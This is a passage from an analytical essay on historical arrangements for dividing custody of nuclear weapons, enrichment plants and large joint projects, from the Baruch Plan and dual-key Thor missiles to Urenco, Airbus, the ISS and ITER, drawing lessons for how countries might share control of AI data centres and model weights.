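With equal shares and a quick response, the seizing country is two bombs ahead of any one neighbour but far behind all four combined. With six of the ten plants, it out-produces the other four countries combined. Even with equal shares, if the others spend six months arguing, the seizing country has a dozen bombs and they have none. The plan was meant to deter a seizure by the threat of an arms race from a roughly even start, and countries without plants would have had to depend on those that had them.

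### Baruch's penalties

Truman chose Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and the worldwide distribution of plants but added punishments for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants and interfering with its work. No permanent member of the Security Council would have been able to use its veto to escape a penalty. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement. Baruch also wanted a larger role for private industry in mining and refining, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider his version more hawkish and more pro-business.

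The public quarrel was mainly about the veto, which probably mattered little. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, up to declaring war. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms. The consultants' design supports them, because a country doesn't need a Security Council vote to take over plants on its own territory. Baruch's best argument was about speed. He said the bomb "does not wait upon debate", and in the example above a five-month delay is decisive. But abolishing the veto would not have made the great powers any quicker to fight one another.

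### Who gives up what first

The consultants proposed that the Authority take control of raw materials first. Acheson's covering letter said it would then move on to production plants and finally to explosives, with the United States releasing information as the Authority needed it. His committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year effort by as much as a year. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when talks began, or even when the Authority opened. The consultants assured American readers that their country would still be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed partway through. This assurance may have helped win support in the American government, but it gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse the plan.

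Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its full knowledge only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, would have had to open its territory to a survey of its uranium at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn, having given up little. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

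Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order on 19 June. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. The veto would stay, and two committees would study the exchange of information and the prevention of harmful uses. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have had to give them up in return for a promise it had no reliable way to check.

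Smaller steps might have narrowed the gap for weapons, because a country can destroy bombs in batches and stop if the other side stops. Information is harder to trade this way. American planners would have learned where half the mines were from a half-finished survey of Soviet uranium, and the Soviet Union could not have taken that information back. The United States likewise could not have taken back anything it disclosed about reactors.

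### The vote of December 1946

The Soviet position on inspection shifted. In July Gromyko said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned his superiors that they appeared to oppose verification altogether. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, then suggested permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the idea on 9 November, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers.

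Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. On 20 December the Commission approved his plan in principle, and Gromyko withdrew from the discussion (The Harvard Crimson, *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission*, 1946). On 30 December, after 82 meetings by Time's count, the Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in a New York Herald Tribune article that Columbia University reprints as *1946*, called this a triumph for the American plan and said the only major disagreement was over the veto on punishments. Gromyko had even accepted that inspectors could make some decisions by majority vote.

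The victory had no effect, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The dispute over sequence also continued. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reports that in March 1947 Gromyko was still insisting that the United States destroy its bombs before anybody signed a control treaty. According to the Department of Energy's online history, published by OSTI, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

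### Why it failed

One explanation for the plan's failure is its design. The plan had to give the United States enough access to be sure there was no secret Soviet programme, and Stalin's government regarded that much access as a threat in itself. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have satisfied both governments. Fewer inspectors or a softer clause on the veto would not have solved this conflict.

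Wallace criticized the order of the plan's steps, which negotiators could in principle have changed. They might have matched each Soviet disclosure with an American concession of similar value, though the two governments would have had to agree on what each disclosure and concession was worth.

There may also have been no deal that both sides would accept. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Many American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Truman would not give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes to make failure likely.

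This last explanation seems the strongest, but it is partly tied to the problem of sequence. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was an interested party speaking in hindsight, but his account fits the timing of the Soviet programme. A fairer schedule would probably not have saved the plan in 1946. The Authority never built a plant, so the episode provides no evidence on whether spreading plants among nations would have deterred a seizure.

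### Spreading data centres instead

Some current proposals suggest that an AI consortium could place data centres in several member countries. Controlling the chips inside them may be easier than controlling nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Each item on the main international list of nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

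How much a country gained by seizing a data centre would depend on what was inside. Suppose five members have equal shares of the consortium's compute, and the joint model took three months to train on all of it. A country that seized only chips would need about 15 months to repeat the work on its fifth of the compute, assuming it had the data and methods and lost no efficiency. This is close to the warning time the consultants hoped for in 1946. A country with three fifths would need five months.

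If the seized site held unencrypted weights, the seizing country would have a working model the same day. The others would still have the model if their own sites held copies, and with equal shares they would have four times as much compute to run it on. Some of the balance would therefore survive, but the others would lose their year of warning. If the seizing country instead had three fifths of the compute, it could run more copies than all the others combined.

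The 1946 plan relied on a seizure being an unmistakable public act, but the host of an AI project might not need to seize anything. It could copy the weights unnoticed and run them on chips it already owned for other purposes. To recover the danger signal, the members would have to forbid one another to own large data centres outside the project, much as the Authority would have monopolised uranium. This would be very difficult because private companies build data centres for ordinary business. Encrypted weights or a kill switch might restore some of the delay, if they worked.

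Zaidi and Dafoe use the plan mainly as evidence of how governments bargain over a powerful technology. They warn that it is a single case, that private companies lead AI development, and that nuclear activity is easier to verify than AI development. They add that more nuclear weapons are of little use once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point where more capability stops being useful. If they are right, even a short lead after a seizure could matter more than it would have with bombs.

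Belfield also borrows from nuclear history, but from later institutions. He proposes counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries run their own reactors and admit inspectors. For training frontier models, he suggests a joint project of the United States and its allies, leaving agreements with adversaries to the final phase. This avoids the need for the bargain that Baruch failed to get, but leaves the main rivals outside. Gibbons, who thinks nuclear analogies generally misdirect AI policy, would presumably reject the 1946 model too.

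The consultants admitted that their plan depended on uranium. They wrote that the problem would become vastly harder if people could soon get atomic energy from clay or iron. Belfield similarly admits that his compute proposals would be much less compelling if developers found far more efficient algorithms or learned to train models across many scattered sites. Nuclear weapons still require uranium, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling for years. An authority that controlled only the largest data centres would have to keep extending its control to smaller ones.

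## Dual-key missiles and jointly owned enrichment plants

From the late 1950s, Western governments shared some nuclear weapons and enrichment plants, although no international authority ever took over the world's atomic plants. The United States stationed missiles in allied countries under rules that required two governments to agree before launch. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium through a joint company, and France led another in which Iran bought a stake. The missiles are the nearest historical case to divided custody, since each government held something needed to fire them. The companies divided only ownership, which worked well for some partners but badly for Iran.

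### Thor and its two keys

In February 1958 Britain agreed to take American Thor missiles, which could reach targets deep inside the Soviet Union from eastern England. The UK Government's *Supply to the United Kingdom Government of Intermediate Range Ballistic Missiles* (1958) sets out the terms. Britain provided the sites and would own and operate the missiles once it had trained crews. The warheads stayed in American "ownership, custody and control", and any launch needed a joint decision by the two governments.

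This rule was enforced with two keys. Each launch crew was British apart from one American authentication officer. The British could start the countdown, but the missile would not launch until the American turned his key, which armed the warhead. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the crew waited for a coded order from the prime minister and the American for a separate one from the president. Each country could therefore prevent a launch but not order one alone, and Harold Macmillan told Parliament that the Americans had "negative control" in this sense.

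Even so, Britain had more say over Thor than over the American bombers on its airfields, because a British crew could keep a Thor missile on the ground by doing nothing. *A matter of joint decision* explains that the Murphy-Dean Agreement of June 1958 set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces in Britain or British forces with American warheads. But according to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower would not give Britain a veto over American forces and promised consultation only as far as circumstances allowed. Britain could not have enforced that promise, just as it could not have enforced its wartime right of consent.

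The British could have seized a site fairly easily. About a thousand British officers and men ran each group of 15 missiles, enough to overpower the American officers and take their keys. If the warhead was already on the missile, little else would have stopped them, and an engineer could probably have wired around the switch without the key. Storing the warheads somewhere safer would have made the missiles slower to fire. A press commentary from the period, held by the National Security Archive, pointed out that arming the missiles under purely American custody might waste precious time.

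Britain had little reason to try, because it already had its own nuclear bombs and aircraft to drop them. It also could not have kept its Thor missiles working for long, since every spare part came from the United States.

The agreement ran for at least five years, after which either government could end it with six months' notice. All 20 squadrons had shut down by September 1963, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*. Thor was an easy target because it stood above ground and needed fuelling before launch, and newer missiles could do the same job from American soil or from submarines. The two governments ended the arrangement on good terms, but by then neither needed the missiles.

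### Coded locks

Allies elsewhere in Europe had no bombs of their own, so a seized American warhead would have been worth much more to them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, sent President Kennedy a report on the problem in February 1961. According to an appraisal in the National Security Archive, the committee had long thought American custody "fictional" and believed that the allies in practice shared possession of the weapons.

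A visitor to allied bases in April 1962 noted that the American custodians at Air Force sites did not control who entered the fenced areas where the weapons stood (National Security Archive, 1962). The custodians kept track of the weapons and relied on local allied troops to deal with intruders. Allied personnel even helped enforce the rule against leaving any American alone with a weapon.

Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allied forces while engineers worked on a lock. They developed the permissive action link, a switch that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. A soldier who had captured both the weapon and its American guard would still need the code, which could be kept in another country. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness.

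Kennedy had decided to resume the deliveries by 1 May 1962, when officials briefed the congressional committee, according to the National Security Archive's *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). The White House policy paper on locks included the options of fitting them only to quick-reaction weapons, such as the Jupiter missile, and of exempting American forces. Kennedy chose the widest coverage, and the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), dated 6 June, ordered locks for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those for American units. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks, says they were meant to stop terrorists and rogue American troops, among others, but identifies concern about allies as the original motivation.

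Some weapons had locks by the Cuban missile crisis that October, but the Jupiters in Turkey did not, and Turkey controlled the missiles themselves. According to a history of the locks hosted by Columbia University, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than allow a launch without Kennedy's permission. The order was a crude substitute for a lock, and it depended on the commander reaching the missiles in time.

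A technical summary on The President and the Bomb shows that early locks took a four-digit code, which allows 10,000 combinations. Someone trying one every ten seconds would find the code within about 28 hours, and in half that time on average. Six digits would raise the maximum to 116 days. Later designs also disabled the weapon after a few wrong guesses, so nobody could try every code. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who suggested that bypassing a lock would be very difficult too.

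A locked warhead still contains its uranium or plutonium. A country with its own bomb designers could dismantle the warhead and build a new weapon from the material, so a lock would have delayed Britain much less than Turkey. A lock would not have restrained the United States at all, because even if an ally had held the only code to an American warhead, American factories could have made another without a lock.

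A cryptographic key to a joint AI model likewise gives the partner holding it a veto only until the host can train a replacement model.

### The Multilateral Force

The most ambitious plan for sharing finished weapons was the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear missile ships that several NATO countries would own and crew together. According to the Wilson Center, American officials hoped it would reassure Europeans who doubted the United States would still defend them once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. The Press' *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963) described 26 or more ships, probably converted freighters, carrying about 200 Polaris missiles.

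Mixed crews were meant to prevent seizure, because a government that wanted a ship for itself would have had to rely on its own sailors to overpower everyone else's. The United States tested how a mixed crew would live and work together on a destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, which sailed with sailors from several NATO navies in 1964 and 1965. They got along reasonably well, but the trial could not show what they would do if their governments quarrelled. The wider plan also included bombers and submarines with all-British or all-American crews. Britain and the United States could withdraw their own forces whenever they judged that supreme national interests required it, an option the other members would not have had.

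Every partner was to have a veto over the missiles, according to Time's *Multibafflement*, so West Germany could have blocked a launch but not ordered one. The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF* reported that West Germany was due to pay 40 per cent of the cost. Unless the Americans gave up their special veto, it would have been paying mainly for the right to block launches. The same article reported that the West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, talked openly of persuading the Americans to give up that veto once the force existed.

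In talks with the Americans in late 1964, the British foreign secretary, Patrick Gordon Walker, argued that equality with the Germans depended on control and had little to do with who crewed the ships, according to the National Security Archive. Denis Healey, the defence secretary, foresaw at least three vetoes: one American, one British and one exercised jointly by the non-nuclear members, with perhaps a fourth for Germany. He asked whether vetoes should be enforced physically, with the new coded locks, as well as legally. He also asked how the suppliers would recover the force if NATO collapsed, according to National Security Archive notes of the talks. Ships at sea with mixed crews would have been hard to divide up again.

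The plan never won enough support. Charles de Gaulle rejected it in January 1963 (Kustnetsov, *The Multilateral Force debates*), and France went on building its own weapons. Britain had promised its "best endeavours" at the Nassau summit (Hansard, *Multilateral NATO Nuclear Force*, 1963), but it never liked the surface fleet and proposed a rival scheme (UK Government, *Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal*, 1964). President Johnson stopped pressing his allies at the end of 1964. The Soviet Union also would not sign a non-proliferation treaty while West Germany might get a share in a nuclear fleet. NATO settled for a committee in which the allies discuss nuclear planning.

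I think the German complaint is the part most relevant to AI. A government may be content with a veto if it joins an AI project because it fears what the system might do to it. But if it joins to use the system for its own defence or industry, it needs a right to run the system, and the other members' vetoes could block the use it is paying for.

### Urenco

Jointly owned enrichment plants have lasted much longer than jointly controlled missiles. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium-235 from heavier uranium. In March 1970 they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo and pooled the work in a company called Urenco.

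The national partners were Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN) for the Netherlands, Uranit for Germany, and Britain's atomic energy authority, which a state fuel company replaced in 1971, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. The Dutch and Germans built their pilot plants at Almelo, and the British built theirs at Capenhurst in Cheshire. A German plant followed at Gronau in 1985.

Each country therefore ended up with a whole plant on its own territory, and could have gone on enriching uranium if the others had left. Their treaty, printed in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), still tied them together. It gave all three a right to equal shares and required a joint committee to decide unanimously on exports, technology transfers and the location of major plants. No member could sell centrifuge enrichment outside the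 partnership, and each had to offer new commercial research to the joint companies before pursuing it alone. The companies also had to fill any order from a member country if that country covered any extra finance the others would not provide.

The members promised not to use the joint plants to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and not to help any country without nuclear weapons to get them. European inspectors and, later, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked compliance, and the three governments also checked it through exchanges of visits. After ten years any member could give a year's notice and leave, so the first possible departure was in July 1982. No member has left. If one had, the secrecy and inspection duties would have continued until the parties agreed on replacements.

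Britain, one of Urenco's equal owners, had rights the others lacked because it already had nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had asked for its help in making reactor fuel for defence, which for British submarines means weapons-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) concludes that the treaty lets Britain build a separate military plant, because its ban on competing plants covers only commercial ones. The Dutch government told its parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate and that Britain had reserved this possibility at the start. The German government had made no public statement. A member that expects a joint project to stay civilian needs to know what its partners may do with the technology outside the project.

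### What Khan took

The partnership's worst failure came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO, a UCN subcontractor, in May 1972. According to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, his security check was a questionnaire, in which he said he planned to become a Dutch citizen and listed his South African wife as Dutch. Within a week he was visiting the Almelo plant without clearance. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes the plant as relaxed, with a snack shop in the centrifuge building.

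Late in 1974 UCN asked Khan to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges into Dutch. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005) puts his unsupervised access to the designs at 16 days. A few months before the translation work, he had written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. According to a Dutch government review, FDO's photographer, Frits Veerman, later told investigators that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch authorities grew suspicious and in October had Khan moved to other work, but did not arrest him. He left for Pakistan on 15 December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

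| Step in Pakistan | Date | Time since Khan left |
|---|---|---|
| First uranium enriched | April 1978 | 2 years 4 months |
| Enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon | Mid-1980s | About 10 years |
| First nuclear tests | May 1998 | 22 years 5 months |

The middle row best measures how much time Pakistan needed, because Pakistan delayed its tests for political reasons and carried them out within three weeks of India's tests that month. Even with stolen designs, Pakistan took about a decade to make enough material for one bomb, because centrifuges need precise parts that Pakistani industry could not produce.

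The list of suppliers may therefore have mattered as much as the drawings. Tam Dalyell, a British member of parliament, made this argument in a parliamentary debate (Hansard 1979). He complained that people in the Netherlands had known of the breach for four years without telling Britain or West Germany. He thought that if British officials had known, they might have realised why Pakistan wanted to buy high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors, and blocked the sales. His complaint seems fair, because the committee the partners had set up to guard their technology, which made decisions unanimously, could not act on information that one member withheld.

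Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister who had been economy minister in 1975, said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan free so that the agency could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. Laufer also writes that American officials twice talked the Dutch out of arresting Khan.

In the public version of its report, a Dutch inquiry could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secrets, but found it plausible that Pakistan had got the technology through him, according to *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* from Kernenergie in Nederland, an archive on Dutch nuclear power. The secret 1979 version concluded that he had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge held at FDO (Kernenergie in Nederland, 2005). The government did not release the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005)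 until December 2005.

### Sealed centrifuges

Urenco's technology has since spread to France and the United States under tighter rules. The four governments signed a treaty at Cardiff that took effect in 2006 (UK Government, *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, 2007). Urenco's centrifuge know-how moved to a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company, owned equally by Urenco and the French company Areva (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Areva's successor, Orano, now holds Areva's half. An earlier agreement, from 1992, allowed Urenco to build a plant in New Mexico.

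The French and American plants receive their centrifuges as "black boxes". The supplier makes the machines and its own staff install them. The operator feeds in uranium gas, runs the plant and sells the product, but may not open a centrifuge or study how it works. The host still benefits, since the New Mexico plant, for example, has a contract to enrich uranium for two Tennessee Valley Authority nuclear power stations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014).

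If the supplier withdrew, the installed machines would keep spinning, probably for many years, but the host could not replace them. It would have to develop its own centrifuge before they wore out. Sealing the machines makes this take longer because the host has no design to copy. A host willing to break the agreement could open one, but it would still have to work out how to make the parts.

Control of the supplier also gives its owners a power that the treaties do not. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, neither treaty lets the Netherlands, Germany or France forbid a British military enrichment plant, but any of them could try to block the sale of centrifuges to it through votes inside the Enrichment Technology Company. The panel expects them to allow the sale.

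A black box would not have stopped Khan, because he worked on the supplier's side, where people have to see the drawings. Giving a partner country a sealed server with an AI model's weights inside would have the same weakness. The seal might keep out the partner's technicians, but the developer's own engineers and contractors could still copy the model. They could also do more harm than Khan did, because stolen weights need only chips to run, while Pakistan still had years of manufacturing to do after it got his drawings.

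### Iran's share of Eurodif

Iran tried to secure enriched uranium by buying a stake in a foreign plant. In 1973 France, Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif to build a large enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran in effect took its place. Iran owned 40 per cent of a Franco-Iranian company, Sofidif, which owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, so Iran indirectly owned 10 per cent of Eurodif. The shah's government also lent $1 billion for construction and expected the right to buy a tenth of the output.

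After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the shah's nuclear programme and stopped its payments to Eurodif. When Iran later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. The two countries disputed the loan until 1991, when France agreed to repay about $1.6 billion including interest. Iran kept its shares, but the plant ran until 2012 without sending it any enriched uranium.

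Eurodif shows how little a shareholder can do when the plant, its staff and the export licence are all in another country. Iranian officials have often cited the case as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign suppliers, though Iran had broken off its contracts first. Urenco's founders, by contrast, had a treaty right to have their orders filled, and each had a plant at home in case that right was not honoured.

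Iran then turned to Khan. By the late 1980s he was selling it centrifuge technology, and inspectors later found an extensive enrichment programme there based on Urenco's designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, think Iran probably could not have developed centrifuge enrichment without his network. We can't know whether Iran would still have bought from Khan if it had received deliveries from Tricastin, but a government that wanted the option of a bomb would have had reason to.

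A country with shares in a joint AI company but no data centre would be more exposed than Iran was. A cautious buyer of reactor fuel can store several years' supply at home before any dispute begins, but a country can't stockpile an AI system's future work. To be sure of keeping the service, it would need its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run them, which a project with divided custody is designed to deny its members.

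## Airbus, the Space Station and ITER, built from national parts

The partners in Airbus, the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER each build a physical part of the finished machine, unlike Iran, which owned part of a French enrichment plant but made nothing for it. None of these partnerships has broken up, even though Russia belongs to two of them and most of its partners have imposed sanctions on it. But all three have lost years to parts that arrived late or did not fit. Politicians who call for an "Airbus for AI", a laboratory shared by several countries, usually mention that these partnerships have lasted but leave out the delays.

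### Airbus

France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970 because neither had a company that could take on the American airliner makers alone. Spain soon joined, and Britain became a full member in 1979. Until 2001 Airbus was a consortium of four national firms, and each built a part of every aircraft roughly in line with its stake. The governments lent much of the money for new models and wanted factories and skilled jobs in return. The A380, a double-deck airliner launched in December 2000, followed the same pattern:

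| Country | Stake in the consortium | Main parts of the A380 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 37.9% | Nose, centre fuselage, final assembly in Toulouse |
| Germany | 37.9% | Front and rear fuselage, tail fin, cabin fitting in Hamburg |
| Britain | 20% | Wings |
| Spain | 4.2% | Horizontal tail |

A wing suits this arrangement well. The factory at Broughton, in Wales, delivers it nearly complete, and it attaches to the fuselage at fixed points that both sides agree on before production starts. The fitters in Toulouse need to know where the bolts go and what loads the joint carries, but not how Broughton made the wing.

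Wiring cannot be divided so cleanly between countries, because it runs through almost every section of the aircraft. An A380 contains about 500 kilometres of it, and the layout changes whenever an airline picks a different cabin. According to Shelley's *What can go wrong when you give IT the large*, the German and Spanish offices used version 4 of the design program Catia, while the French and British offices used version 5. Engineers in Hamburg therefore could not enter their wiring changes in the shared digital model in France, and the finished cables did not fit the aircraft.

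CNNMoney's *Big plane, big problems* (2007) describes assembled A380s flying from Toulouse to Hamburg, where workers replaced the wiring by hand. Another 20 aircraft needed the same work, and Airbus did not expect to have common software until the end of 2008. The first delivery slipped by about two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall*. The same newspaper's *Airbus Hit Hard by A380 Setback* put the total cost of the delays at more than $6 billion.

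DW's *Overruns Force Re-Think* blames these problems on the decision to split production among countries to keep the partners happy. Management already knew about the mismatch. According to Calleam's case study *Airbus*, the A380's programme manager tried to move the German designers onto the French system in 2001 but met strong resistance, reportedly out of rivalry and national pride. Airbus was by then becoming a single company, though FlightGlobal asked whether it had kept the old consortium's problems.

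Boeing had no national stakes to respect when it gave much of its 787 to outside suppliers, yet it delivered the aircraft more than three years late. Dividing a tightly connected design is risky whoever does it. At Airbus, the national stakes seem to have added to that risk by making it harder to fix a known fault while it was still cheap to fix.

The division has lasted, though, and Britain has kept the wing work despite twice giving up its place in Airbus. The government pulled out in 1969, but the British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor because the French and Germans needed its wing designers. In 2006 BAE Systems sold its 20 per cent stake, and the wing factory at Broughton carried on as before. Britain has done much better with only a plant than Iran did with only shares. A partner that wanted to build the same airliners alone would have to replace factories and design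 teams in three other countries, which would probably take most of a decade.

### The Space Station

An airliner's wing needs nothing more from Wales once it is bolted on, apart from spare parts. The Space Station's segments depend on one another every day. NASA's guide, *The International Space Station*, lists the main dependencies:

- Russia provides the propulsion that raises the station's orbit and moves it out of the way of debris.
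- American gyroscopes control the station's attitude (which way it points) from day to day. When they reach their limits, or a spacecraft docks, Russian thrusters take over.
- American solar arrays send power to the Russian segment, which does not make enough of its own.
- American satellites carry most communications with the ground.

Each agency on the International Space Station controls the hardware it supplied, and its crew members train to repair only their own segment. NASA does not think the US and Russian segments could operate separately, and taking them apart would be dangerous because they share software and are joined by many connections.

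If Russia withdrew its propulsion, the thin air at that height would drag the station down over a year or two. An American cargo ship, Cygnus, can raise the orbit a little, but it relies on Russian thrusters to keep the station pointing the right way. SpaceX's Dragon has also raised the orbit since 2024, so American dependence on Russia is shrinking. If the United States withdrew instead, the Russian segment would be short of power and would use up its fuel holding its position.

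The gap in American crewed launches after the Space Shuttle is a good measure of how long a partner takes to replace a missing part. The United States retired the Shuttle in July 2011 and could not launch its own astronauts again until May 2020. For almost nine years it bought seats on Russian Soyuz capsules, at prices that reached about $90 million each. The United States had a large space industry and was replacing something it had already built once, but it had little urgency while Russia was willing to sell seats.

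Relying on Russia had delayed the station from the start. The Zvezda service module, which provides living quarters and engines, reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late, because the Russian government had not paid for it on time. NASA commissioned a substitute in case Zvezda never arrived, a very wasteful form of duplication but probably a sensible one.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the new sanctions the United States announced that day, put the space station partnership to its real test. Dmitry Rogozin, who ran the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall if the West blocked cooperation. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, told Vladimir Putin that Russia would leave the station after 2024.

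Russia did not leave. In the same month as Borisov's announcement, the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members, and that autumn an American flew on a Soyuz and a Russian on a Dragon. In 2023 Russia committed to stay until 2028. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026), the two countries have now agreed to operate the station through 2030 and wind it down together late that year.

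The European Space Agency's Mars rover was due to leave on a Russian rocket in September 2022 and land on a Russian platform. Europe suspended the mission within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, later ended the cooperation, and put off the launch until at least 2028. The rover could be stored for years, but a space station with people on board needs propulsion and power all the time, so neither side could stop supplying its part without endangering its own crew.

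NASA and Roscosmos depend on each other, but this has not helped them agree on repairs. For months they have argued about what is causing small air leaks in Zvezda and how to fix them. On 5 June 2026 the leak doubled to about two pounds of air a day while Russia was working on a crack. NASA had five astronauts wait in their Dragon capsule for roughly two hours in case they had to evacuate, while Roscosmos said there was no immediate threat, according to the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). Turner (2026) points out in *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* that the scare complicates a wish in NASA and Congress to keep the station until at least 2032. NASA can protect its crew from a fault in the Russian segment, but it has to persuade Russia to repair it. Members of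 a joint AI project could easily disagree in the same way about whether a fault in one member's part was dangerous.

### ITER

ITER, under construction in southern France, is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold extremely hot gas while its atoms fuse. Seven members share the construction. The European Union, as host, is responsible for five elevenths, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States for one eleventh each.

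ITER's members contribute mostly in kind, by supplying finished parts. *Status of ITER* (Abreu and Pitts, 2026) puts the in-kind share at about 90 per cent of the machine. Each member has a domestic agency that orders its parts, usually from its own industry, and ships them to France. The member gets credit for a part at a value fixed in advance, whatever it ends up costing.

This spares members from arguing over each other's overruns, but it also means nobody knows the total cost. A 2001 plan put construction at about €5.9 billion in 2008 prices. By 2016 the estimate was €18–22 billion, or €44 billion when scaled up from American costs, according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*. ITER called the larger figure highly inaccurate, partly because American contracts cost much more. The latest plan would add another €5 billion, according to *ITER's new project baseline*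 by the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, though that estimate was still under review at the time.

The seven members share all the intellectual property, so a member that does one eleventh of the work is entitled to everything learned in the project. But a country's manufacturers can't learn to make the parts from drawings alone, and the members wanted that experience too. Six of the seven made superconducting cable for the main ring of magnets, and both Europe and Japan wound the coils. Using one supplier would surely have been cheaper, but all 19 coils, including a spare, were in France by December 2023, and several places in the world can now make them.

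Work on the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber itself, went much less well. The vessel consists of nine sectors of 440 tonnes each, four from Korea and five from Europe. Engineers lower each sector into the pit as a module with its thermal shield and two magnet coils, and must then weld the sector to its neighbours. They installed the first module in May 2022, but its edges were not quite the right shape, and they decided that welding it in place would be too difficult. They removed it, and did not permanently install a module until April 2025.

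The misshapen edges that stopped the work in 2022 were on Korean sectors. A mismatch between Korean and European parts could not have been the cause, because the first European sector did not reach the site until October 2024. The failure was between a national supplier and the central team that had to do the welding.

The thermal shields, also from Korea, had a worse fault. Chloride had corroded their cooling pipes, causing leaks that Abreu and Pitts say would have made the finished reactor inoperable. Workers have replaced pipes and machined the panels, and they are adding new pipes where they can no longer reach the old ones. Either fault could have happened in a national project, but in a divided one a single member's mistake idles six others, and the central team cannot simply dismiss the supplier.

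In 2024 ITER proposed a new schedule:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, as a brief low-energy test | 2034, with a more complete machine |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for high fusion power | 2035 | 2039 |

ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the delay to the pandemic, the difficulty of making parts for the first time, poor quality control and over-optimistic planning. The delay did less damage than the nine-year slip in first operation suggests, because the test originally planned would have had little scientific value. ITER now aims to reach its main goal, producing ten times as much fusion power as the heating power put in, in 2044.

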